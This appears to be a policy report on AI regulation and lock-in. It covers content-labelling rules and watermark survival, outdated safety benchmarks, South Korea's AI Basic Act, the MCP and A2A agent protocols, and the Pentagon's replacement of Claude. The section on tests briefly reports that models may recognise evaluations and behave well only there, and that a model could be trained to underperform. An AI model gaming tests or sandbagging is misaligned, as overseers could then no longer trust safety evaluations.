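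The technical detail is in the code, which is voluntary. It calls for two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The signature works much like the one on a Korean bank transfer and no longer matches if anyone alters the metadata. Marks should also survive ordinary handling such as a screenshot. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, is optional because the methods are still immature. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

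More than 180 organisations had signed by the time the duties began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One of them, Anthropic, began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide (Stanciuc, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, 2026). Wide use abroad helped GSM and CDMA keep improving, and the European approach may gain the same advantage.

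### Do the marks survive?

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested what happens to marks on AI content posted to social media (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen carried machine-readable signals. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, waited 24 hours, and checked whether each platform had added its own label.

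The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were ones they could detect with Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools. The test was small and used new accounts on a single day, so the ranking of the platforms may not last. But even uploading, which alters a file less than most things people do with it online, removed most of the metadata.

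The researchers also examined 400 posts they had found by searching for subjects such as war and elections. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 carried a platform's label. The creators of some of the others may have removed marks before posting.

These results are a bad sign for the Chinese standard, since it requires metadata and leaves the more durable watermark optional. But the standard lets platforms record their own details in the metadata, so Chinese platforms have a reason to keep the metadata intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test any service inside China.

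Marks that identify AI-generated content sometimes failed because platforms did not read them. OpenAI's files carried ordinary metadata, signed metadata and a watermark, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them. A mark becomes more useful as more platforms and tools can read it, so labelling has a network effect that compute thresholds lack.

Google's SynthID watermark may already be becoming a de facto standard. In the test, files from OpenAI and Runway carried it. The European code asks for marks that work across companies, but Slaughter and May note that the means to do this exist so far only for signed metadata. If platforms come to rely on Google's checking tool in the meantime, the EU could become dependent on one company's technology without requiring it.

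Replacing the Chinese format would take more work than changing a compute threshold. The government could issue a new standard without rewriting the measures, but AI tools would have to write the new metadata, and platforms would have to read both versions for as long as the old files circulated. This would still be much easier than rewriting a bank's website, because files with the old label would continue to open and play.

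In rules for labelling AI-made content, the definition of "AI-made" may become outdated sooner than the label's format. China's metadata records whether AI definitely, possibly or apparently made the content, but has no option for content that is partly AI-made. The difference between partly and fully AI-made content becomes more important as ordinary editing software adopts AI. The European Commission's guidelines exempt minor corrections such as cropping and colour adjustment. Even with those guidelines, trained researchers on Rijsbosch's team often disagreed at first about whether a post was a deepfake.

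### Tests that models outgrow

Safety laws also call for companies to test their most powerful models, and these tests can become outdated within months. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 39 per cent of them correctly. Less than a year later, the company's o1 model scored about 78 per cent on the hardest part, higher than experts with doctorates scored. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test cannot show which is more capable or more dangerous.

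Newer models are also more likely to recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell test material from real use, although people were still better at it. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, a tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 2 per cent. If the next model recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, even though the model misbehaves just as often in real use.

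A law that named a particular test and pass mark could therefore be out of date before companies finished applying it. None of the three laws with compute thresholds does this. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the method. South Korea asks for a plan to manage risks over the system's life.

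This wording avoids requiring an outdated method but leaves companies unsure what would be enough to comply. The EU has no official standard for these evaluations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to another voluntary code instead, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

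A "state of the art" requirement is tied to current practice, so it keeps the law from falling behind the industry but cannot improve the industry's tests. If every company relies on tests that models can recognise as tests, a regulator will find it hard to fault one company for doing the same.

The weaknesses of tests strengthen the case for compute thresholds. The Commission's researchers have also studied how safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) could help judge which models pose a systemic risk. A benchmark would measure ability more directly than computation does. But a legal threshold based on a test score would need a new test whenever models mastered the old one, and a company could keep a model's score down by training it to do badly.

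### South Korea legislates early again

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the Act's safety duties for the most advanced models a world first. The claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, though without fines, and California's for three weeks. The headline of Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) ranks South Korea second.

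South Korea's AI Basic Act covers generative AI, high-performance AI and high-impact AI (systems used in sensitive fields). A system that is both high-performance and high-impact has to meet both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the Act lists the sensitive fields, including the assessment of school pupils, and allows a presidential decree to add more.

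Much of the rest is outside the Act. The privacy association IAPP found that the Act gave little detail on the scope of each duty or which companies had to carry it out, and says that the decree and ministry guidelines have since dealt with these points. This makes some technical choices easy to correct. For example, the government can change the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP without going back to parliament, while California's officials cannot change their state's threshold without the legislature.

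Before the Act took effect, the American think tank ITIF called its labelling duty and compute threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It wanted the government to judge how systems perform instead of making companies report on their procedures. That would be closer to a technology-neutral rule, but it would depend on performance tests, and the tests for the most advanced models become outdated faster than any other part of AI regulation.

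Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference for Global Regulation*, reports that the Act's first year has centred on guidance instead of penalties. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held up this approach as an example to other countries, though it has an obvious interest in lenient enforcement. A year of guidance gives officials a chance to find mistakes before companies have built much around them, but it provides less evidence of how the duties will work once the government enforces them.

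After six months, companies still worried about how to tell whether a system counted as high-impact, according to Edaily. In *From High-Risk AI to Looser Labelling*, Ahn Se-jun (2026) counted nine bills in parliament to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Another would have AI developers add machine-readable marks and the businesses that use their models add labels people can see, much as the EU divides the task. Others would let the state designate high-risk models on national security grounds, or require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

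None of the nine bills had passed by 7 August, and seven were still in committee. Even so, lawmakers were trying to correct the AI Basic Act within months, whereas the accredited certificate kept its special status for more than twenty years.

The certificate's history also shows a danger in leaving technical detail to officials. The financial supervisor's rules, not the 1999 Act, made the security programs compulsory. The ministry in charge of AI can add a requirement as quickly as it can relax one. Companies may also treat an example in its guidelines as the only safe way to comply, even if the AI law allows others.

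## Could early protocols for AI agents become hard to replace?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often with outside tools such as calendars, databases and shops. The language model at its centre only produces text, so a surrounding program has to send requests to the tools and bring back the results. An agent protocol is a standard for these messages.

The two leading protocols for AI agents are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A2A, launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Both spread without a mandate, so if either became hard to replace, the main cause would be the number of systems already using it.

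### From a question to a tool and back

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Am I free on Friday?" The user's calendar company runs an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions as tools. The assistant's software requests a list of these tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The software then gives this list to the model along with the user's question.

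The model then writes a request to search the calendar for Friday's date. The software puts the request into MCP's format and sends it to the server. The server searches the calendar and returns the day's appointments. The software adds them to the model's input, and the model reads them and answers the user.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets the form of the messages between AI assistants and tools, but not how a tool works or how a model chooses one. If 10 assistants each needed a separate connection to each of 100 tools, programmers would write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they would write 110, one for each assistant and one for each tool. MCP has a strong network effect because each new tool makes it more useful for every assistant, and each new assistant makes it more useful to every tool's owner.

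With A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, hands over a task and follows its progress. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives the example of Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to pass long jobs to agents inside other companies' apps.

### Who runs the protocols, and who uses them

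The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. MCP moved there in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026. New members that year included JPMorgan Chase and the Chinese companies Huawei, Lenovo and Ant Group.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP software development kits had more than 700 million downloads in the month to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools reached 98 times their January level by August, but does not give the number of calls.

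The evidence for A2A is thinner. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026), and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. But an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. All these figures also come from the bodies that promote the protocols.

### What the first version of MCP lacked

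The first MCP specification had no standard way to authorise access. MCP began as a way to connect an application to a server on the same computer, where the server usually has the user's permissions and a login matters less. A server on the internet has to check who is making a request and what that person has allowed.

The second version, four months later, added authorisation. It relies on OAuth, an existing standard that lets a program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. Three more versions followed:

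| Version | Main changes | Servers in a November 2026 sample that answered with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release | 17 |
| March 2025 | Remote servers, authorisation | 103 |
| June 2025 | Servers can put questions to the user; structured results | 65 |
| November 2025 | Experimental support for long tasks | 338 |
| July 2026 | No opening handshake or sessions | 149 |

The July 2026 version changed the most. Until then, the two sides began a connection by agreeing on a protocol version. The server could then issue a session number, which every later request had to carry. A company with many machines had to send each user back to the same machine or make all the machines share their records. Since July, every request has carried the details needed to answer it, so any machine can take it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model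 a number to send back with the next request.

This made large services cheaper to run, but an application that supports only the new version cannot communicate with a server that supports only the old ones. Anyone who had built on the experimental support for long tasks also had to rewrite that code. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged the disruption and wrote, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." Its new policy requires at least twelve months' warning before a feature is removed. Before this policy, the Agentic AI Foundation notes, breaking changes could arrive without warning.

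A2A made a similar incompatible change in March 2026 with version 1.0, its first stable specification. The status "working", for example, became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and software written for version 0.3 could not read the new messages. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that the software development kits include a mode for communicating with older software, but that the JavaScript kit for the new version came out four months after the specification.

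### How quickly servers moved

The figures in the table come from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They picked 1,000 remote servers at random from the official MCP registry and sent each one a request in the new form and another in the old form, on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November. In October, they could tell which form 626 of the servers accepted, and 79.7 per cent of those accepted only the old one. In November, they could tell for 549 servers, and 72.9 per cent of those accepted only the old one. The last row of the table overlaps with the others because 123 servers accepted both.

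Part of the fall came from old servers that stopped responding. Of the 422 that accepted only the old form in October and still revealed a version in November, 27 (6.4 per cent) had added the new form. At that monthly rate, it would take about ten and a half months for half of the remaining servers to add it. But 16 of the 27 shared one internet domain, so one operator's decision may account for most of the change. Without that domain, the monthly rate is 2.7 per cent, and it would take about two years for half to add the new form.

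Servers that accepted only the old form were also still joining the registry after the new version came out in July. Of the 1,000 servers, 581 first appeared there more than about four weeks after the release. Even if the other 419 were all among the 499 that accepted only the old form in October, at least 80 of those 499 must have joined after the release.

The survey could not identify the version of most servers that require a login, which made up more than a quarter of the sample. If their owners are more careful than average, the true share of outdated servers is lower. But an earlier study, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo et al., 2025), found that the applications that connect to servers were also slow to update, with only 27.9 per cent supporting the method of carrying messages that MCP had introduced in March 2025.

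### Unsafe settings

Many server owners do not use authorisation, even though it was added to the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55 per cent exposed their tools without any login. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

Other studies give very different shares because they sampled different servers and counted different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that one in nine of those it scanned left something open without a login. It estimated the rate of serious weaknesses at about 7.6 per cent and attributed them mainly to unsafe default settings. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but some of those used a simpler check, such as a fixed key.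 A server that only searches public documents may not need a login, so these shares do not measure how many servers put anyone at risk.

MCP therefore resembles ActiveX in that its makers gave it broad access before they had dealt with the risks. But the gap was in MCP's specification for only four months. Most of the remaining problems are in how people set up their servers, which owners can correct without replacing the protocol.

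### Would a better protocol be able to take over?

A server can accept both the old and new versions of MCP, so its owner can add the new one without waiting for anyone else. In Wang and colleagues' survey, all 27 servers that moved to the new version also kept the old one. Supporting both removes the problem Farrell and Saloner described, in which each firm waits for fear of being alone on the new standard. The same approach could work for a rival protocol, with a program that translates between its messages and MCP's. The specifications are public, so nobody needs permission from a company like Microsoft to write such a program.

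Compatibility also gives people less reason to upgrade. Wang and colleagues advise developers who want their applications to reach most servers to keep supporting the old handshake. As long as they do, the owner of an old server loses little by not upgrading. MCP's rules set no date for retiring old versions. Developers using the programming language Python also kept supporting an old version. About eight years after the release of Python 3, which was incompatible with Python 2, 49 of 51 applications in a study that Wang and colleagues cite still worked with Python 2.

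For most users, old servers that stay in use are only a nuisance. Software makers have to keep paying to support two versions, but the old servers don't stop anyone from using the better one. The problem is more serious when the newer version improves security, because an application that still accepts old connections may also have to accept their weaknesses.

Large operators can speed up the switch to a new protocol. Wang and colleagues note that when QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, spread across the internet, big companies switched almost all their machines at once, while people who ran their own servers took years. If a few assistants come to carry most agent traffic, their makers could retire an old protocol by announcing when they will stop supporting it, but they could also keep a poor one in use.

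One agent protocol has already given way to another while both were young. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, four months after A2A's launch. This is weak evidence about what would happen now that far more software is in place.

### Does AI make software cheaper to change?

A software standard is hard to leave largely because programmers must find, rewrite and test all the code that depends on it. AI models can now do much of this work. Ghumare describes much of the move to A2A 1.0 in Python as "mechanical but wide", meaning it requires simple changes in many places, which suits coding models well. A capable model can also read an ordinary service's documentation and write the code to connect to it, so a tool that does not support MCP is less cut off than a shop that did not support ActiveX was.

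If this is right, AI could also change a government's best decision. In the earlier ten-year example, cutting the switching cost from 30 to 10 would make choosing a standard now better than waiting. But the same rapid progress also makes a better standard more likely to appear. If that chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the break-even switching cost falls from 16 to 10, and choosing early is no better than waiting.

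The evidence so far is indirect. Most people who run MCP servers presumably have access to coding models, since they build tools for AI agents. If rewriting had been the main obstacle, more of them might have moved to the new version within four months. Their slowness does not show that rewriting is still laborious, though, because the old version continued to work and they had little reason to hurry.

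The retirement of AI models is a better test, because requests to a retired model fail. Wang and colleagues cite a study of software that used AI models over the internet, which found that most of the observed moves to a new model came after the old one's retirement date. The code change can be as small as a new model name, although a careful company will also test how the new model behaves. Developers evidently put off even small code changes, which suggests that making code easier to write will not be enough to get them to switch on time.

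None of these studies compares similar migrations with and without AI, so we can't tell from them how much AI saves. Some obstacles would remain however much it saves. Guo and colleagues classed more than half of the 8,401 MCP projects they examined as low-value or abandoned, and an abandoned server has no owner to ask a model to update it. Banks also have to approve changes and answer for any that fail, so South Korean banks would still have had to do both even if an AI model had rewritten their websites overnight.

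The argument is therefore strongest for software that somebody maintains and can test automatically. It applies to the connection between an agent and its tools, and is of little use for judging how hard it is to change the supplier of the model.

### What governments are doing

The main American effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, launched it in February 2026. NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that without trust and interoperability, companies might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative supports standards led by industry, open protocols that programmers develop together, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity.

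NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, and the National Science Foundation is to invest in open agent protocols. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks companies what support they are seeing for MCP, but this was a consultation question and gave MCP no official status.

White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reports that American organisations rely on NIST's voluntary AI standards, including the agent initiative, because the country has no general federal AI law. Government purchasing can make such standards nearly mandatory. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how an American executive order and later purchasing rules in effect required suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. A purchasing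 rule that named MCP could have the same effect without any law on agent protocols.

The centre that leads the initiative is in an uncertain position. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three of its senior officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The initiative may continue because another part of NIST shares the work on agents, but it seems unlikely to impose a protocol soon.

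Large Chinese companies have adopted the same protocols as American companies. Huawei has made A2A the standard for agents on its operating system, HarmonyOS, and Tencent's WeChat is adding A2A so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. MCP and A2A therefore already have the wide foreign use that GSM and CDMA had. A government that required its own national protocol would give up that advantage, as Japan did with PDC.

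### Formal standards now or later?

Supporters of formal standards want to prevent incompatible systems from becoming established. Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told the conference that White covered that fragmentation would raise companies' costs and make it harder for them to operate across borders. Wasi and colleagues argue that laws should define what AI has to achieve and that international technical standards should define how companies demonstrate it. Their proposal concerns machine-readable labels about a system's risks, but much of their reasoning would also apply to agent protocols.

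The objection to a formal standard is that it would freeze an early design. A law requiring MCP as it stood in January 2025 would have mandated a protocol with no standard way to authorise access. By November 2026, only 17 of the 523 servers that accepted the old handshake answered with that version. The protocol went through five versions in about twenty months, spaced about five months apart. The European Union's first AI standard took almost three years and five months, enough time for about eight new versions of MCP at that pace.

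Wasi and colleagues argue that a standard can be divided into parts with separate version numbers, so that revising one part doesn't reopen the rest. MCP has moved in this direction, with optional extensions that have their own versions. However, version numbers don't help much if a law requires a specific version and parliament has to vote to adopt the next one.

The case for delaying a mandate on the messages themselves is stronger than the case for imposing one now. A mandate is most useful when rival systems are splitting the market. At present, MCP and A2A do different jobs, belong to the same foundation and are supported by companies that compete directly with each other. Waiting would therefore do little harm, and the designs are still changing fast.

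Authorisation is different because the technology for it is mature, but many server owners neglect it. In August 2026, NIST wrote that OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs an identity, can already meet many of the needs of agents inside companies. A draft from the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, also proposes building on existing standards instead of inventing new ones for agents. If a server handles private data or takes actions for a user, a government could require it to check who is calling and what the caller may do. This rule would apply equally to MCP, A2A and whatever replaces them.

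## Does early adoption of AI tie a country down even without a mandate?

France had a popular online network more than a decade before most of the world had the web. From the early 1980s, the telephone administration handed out Minitel terminals, small screens with keyboards that connected to remote computers over the telephone line. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* reports that the first service was a phone directory, which people could explore for free. The government later required Minitel for a few tasks, such as university registration, but the network spread mostly because it was cheap and easy to use. By the end of the 1980s, every adult in France had access to it, at least through a public terminal. In December 1995, Kessler put the number of terminals at 7 million.

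France then adopted the internet late. The Czech Statistical Office's *Percentage of households having access to the internet at home* reproduces figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. The EU-15 are the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004.

| | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 23 | 34 | 41 | 49 | 62 | 63 |
| EU-15 | 39 | 46 | 54 | 59 | 64 | 68 |
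| Germany | 46 | 60 | 67 | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Italy | 34 | 34 | 40 | 43 | 47 | 53 |

In 2006 France was about three and a half years behind the EU-15 in internet adoption. By 2008 it was less than a year behind. In 2011, according to Eurostat, 76 per cent of French households were online, compared with 73 per cent in the EU as a whole, which by then included many poorer countries.

Researchers disagree about how much of the delay Minitel caused. Many people blamed France Telecom's monopoly, but *Technological national learning in France* argues that the country's early lead in electronic commerce was the real obstacle. Brousseau and Kraemer (2003), in *Globalization and E-Commerce III*, attribute the delay only partly to Minitel and an older system for exchanging business documents. Until the late 1990s, French leaders were focused on opening the economy to competition and did not treat the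 internet as a priority. French shops were also efficient, so people had less reason to buy online. Italy had nothing on Minitel's scale but still fell behind France during these years, so a country could be slow for other reasons.

Minitel could still plausibly have slowed France's move to the internet. Brousseau and Chaves (2004), in *Diffusion and Impact of E-Commerce*, describe a vicious circle in which French companies put off going online because they gained little from it while so few of their customers and suppliers were there. Their older systems worked well enough in the meantime. But the household figures exaggerate the loss, since people who ordered goods through Minitel were already shopping electronically. Brousseau and Kraemer add that this early experience gave France skills that helped it catch up.

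Japan fared better with ISDN, a digital telephone service that carried data faster than an ordinary line. In 2000 Japanese households had 9.6 million ISDN lines and American households had 1.9 million, although the United States had more than twice as many people. DSL, which sends data much faster over ordinary telephone wires, then made ISDN obsolete. Yet by 2002 Japan had the fastest and cheapest broadband in the world, because changes in regulation had let in new companies, which brought new technology and started a price war. A 100-megabit-per-second connection cost about $60 a month, roughly what Americans paid for 3 to 5 megabits per second.

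ISDN and Minitel differed in how much people had built on them. A household that replaced ISDN with DSL kept the same computer, email and websites. A household that gave up Minitel had to buy a computer, and every company with a Minitel service had to build a website. How far an early adopter of AI is tied down should likewise depend on what it has built around the AI. The US military recently had to find out how far it was tied down.

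### How the Pentagon left Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that on 27 February the president ordered the federal government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The defence secretary also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon's contractors from using its models for military work.

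The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Anthropic was the first AI company cleared for classified networks, in late 2024, and that Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Claude worked inside other software, including Palantir's Maven system, which sorts and analyses intelligence.

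Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir called it simple, and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. But engineers also had to take Claude out of each system separately, security officials had to approve whatever replaced it, and staff had to learn the new model's habits. People who knew these steps disagreed widely about how long they would take:

| Who | Forecast in early 2026 |
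|---|---|
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | More than a month |
| Unnamed people familiar with the dispute | Three months or longer |
| Joe Saunders, head of a government contractor | 12 to 18 months for certification |

Stanley's forecast is from Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*, the second forecast is from *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, and Saunders's is from Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

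The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC found in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, in a story that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that target because Claude was in several systems, according to the Korean outlet inews24.

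Anthropic fought the designation in court throughout. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's defeat on 25 September. Nearly all the work had already gone elsewhere by then, so a victory would have come too late to prevent the move.

Seven months is quick for a military that, in the words of former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn, can need "months and months and months" to install Microsoft Office. It helped that the order came from the president, that three American rivals were eager for the work, and that the Pentagon was using Claude much like a chatbot. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude was not connected to anything that could issue a weapon command. An organisation that had handed whole processes to AI agents would have had more to rebuild.

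Nobody has published the cost of the move or measured whether the replacements work as well. In March, many military users thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up, according to The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said that by September Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the lack of agents and email access on those systems, which would have slowed any model down.

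Kahn worried most about the first months with a new model, when people still look for the old one's mistakes. Suppose Claude gets 5 per cent of its summaries wrong and experienced staff catch four out of five of the errors, so 1 per cent slip through. If the new model gets 4 per cent wrong but staff catch only half of the errors, 2 per cent slip through. Although the new model makes fewer mistakes, twice as many would go undetected until staff learned its weaknesses.

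Michael said the Pentagon's mistake was relying on a single model in an industry where the leader changes every month. That criticism would apply to any supplier, not just Anthropic.

### What is hard to replace?

The Pentagon changed its AI models but kept most of what they ran on and what was built on them. A country that adopts AI widely also commits itself to chips, cloud services, specially trained versions of models, staff habits and contracts. The times in this table are rough estimates for a government with at least one acceptable alternative. Only the second row is based on a documented case.

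| Layer | What has to change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Equipment, and software written for it | Three to six years |
| The model | Connections, tests, security approvals | Days for a simple chatbot; about seven months at the Pentagon |
| Fine-tuned versions | Training and testing on a new model | Weeks to a few months |
| Cloud services and stored data | Copying the data, rewriting software | Months to two years |
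| Staff skills | Habits, instructions, knowledge of typical errors | Weeks to months |
| Contracts | Renegotiation or expiry | Whatever the contract says |

Chips tie a country down the most because they are expensive and last for years. An owner who replaces a fifth of its chips each year needs five years to change supplier without scrapping any early, and has to run two kinds side by side in the meantime. Much AI software also relies on CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to adapt that software before it runs well on other chips. Data center buildings and their power supplies can outlast several generations of chips, so a country that owns them can keep using them whichever chip supplier it picks.

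Part of the difficulty of switching cloud providers is the time it takes to move data. A ministry with 10 petabytes of records (10 million gigabytes) would need about three months to copy them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Rewriting programs that depend on one cloud company's own databases and tools will usually take longer. This dependence on one company's software is the part of AI adoption most like the Korean banks' websites.

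Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a user's own examples, such as past tax rulings. The result is a set of changes to one model's parameters, which do not fit another model. The examples do, and repeating the training is fairly cheap. By the formula used for compute thresholds, training a model of 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes

6 × 30 billion × 100 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

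Eight chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about an hour and a half. Checking that the new version handles tax rulings correctly would take much longer. If a government had let its supplier keep the only copy of the examples, it would have to collect them again.

Network effects matter less here than they did for Minitel. One ministry can change its model without the others changing theirs, and they can still exchange documents. Agent protocols also help, since a tool that works with one company's assistant can often work with another's. Organizations in a country are therefore unlikely to get stuck waiting for each other to switch. The more likely problem is that thousands of separate switches, each manageable alone, add up to more work than the country's engineers can handle.

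### What countries are signing up to

National AI deals differ greatly in which of these layers they involve. In February 2025 Estonia agreed with OpenAI to give secondary-school pupils a version of ChatGPT made for education, starting that September with two year groups. If Estonia later decided to replace it, teachers would have to adapt their lessons and pupils would lose some saved work, but schools could have another chatbot by the next term.

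The United Arab Emirates made a much deeper commitment. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build using Nvidia chips. Changing the chips would be harder than changing the model that runs on them, and the supply of new chips depends on American export licences. American policy on those licences can change quickly, as it did with the short-lived AI Diffusion Framework, which set limits on chip exports country by country.

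An executive order of July 2025 told the US Commerce Department to support groups of American companies that offer other countries complete AI packages, with chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. A package suits a country with few engineers, because someone else makes the parts work together. But if the contract treats the parts as one product, a customer who wants to change only the model has to renegotiate the deal for the chips as well. The model, otherwise the easiest part to replace, then becomes as hard to replace as any other.

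Many of the best models from Chinese companies, by contrast, are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the parameters and run them on their own machines. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of its Qwen model that a ministry in another country has downloaded, and the ministry can stop using it whenever it likes. Singapore's national AI programme has built versions of its Sea-Lion models, which specialise in South-East Asian languages, on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It could do so because it had its own language data and tests, an example of how little a careful user needs to depend on any one model.

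Open weights do not remove every risk. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and its developer may keep the next version private. A buyer also cannot easily tell from the parameters whether the developer trained the model to slant its answers on politics. These risks are reasons to be able to switch models, but they do not make switching much harder.

South Korea is funding its own AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC and the start-up Upstage, to compete for public support. At the first review, in January 2026, it dropped two teams, including Naver's. The reviewers did not accept Naver's model as independent work because it used a component with parameters from Qwen. The contest resembles the American approach to high-definition television, in which rival designs competed before the government chose a standard.

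A Korean model would still depend on foreign chips, and Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of them. The project would become hard to undo if the state required ministries or banks, for instance, to use the winning models. Domestic developers would then have a protected market and a reason to defend it. SEED also began as a sensible answer to dependence on foreign technology, and public bodies were still waiting for an alternative a quarter of a century later. As long as ministries may use whatever works best, South Korea would lose little more than its subsidy if a Korean model disappointed.

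### Adopt now or wait?

The simplest argument for adopting AI early is that people learn to use a technology by using it. French companies learned to sell online through Minitel, and South Korea's manufacturers learned to make phones for the world by building CDMA networks first. An early adopter also starts saving time sooner. The official who compared Claude with government systems described a twelvefold difference. That is one person's impression of some tasks, but even a tenth of that difference would save enough time to offset much of the work of switching later.

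The argument for waiting is that AI models keep improving. A country that signs a ten-year contract for today's models commits itself to technology that will look primitive long before the contract ends. Satisfied early users may also overlook newer technology. Brousseau and Chaves report that French companies saw no advantage in the internet over their existing systems when it opened to business in the mid-1990s. Those companies missed much of the innovation of the following years, and Japanese phone makers had a similar experience.

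Most governments can treat the layers separately. In the earlier ten-year example, with an even chance that something better would appear, choosing at once was right if switching later cost less than 16, or about a year and a half of benefits. Subscribing to a chatbot surely passes that test. A large data centre full of one company's chips may not, unless the country would gain a lot from having it straight away.

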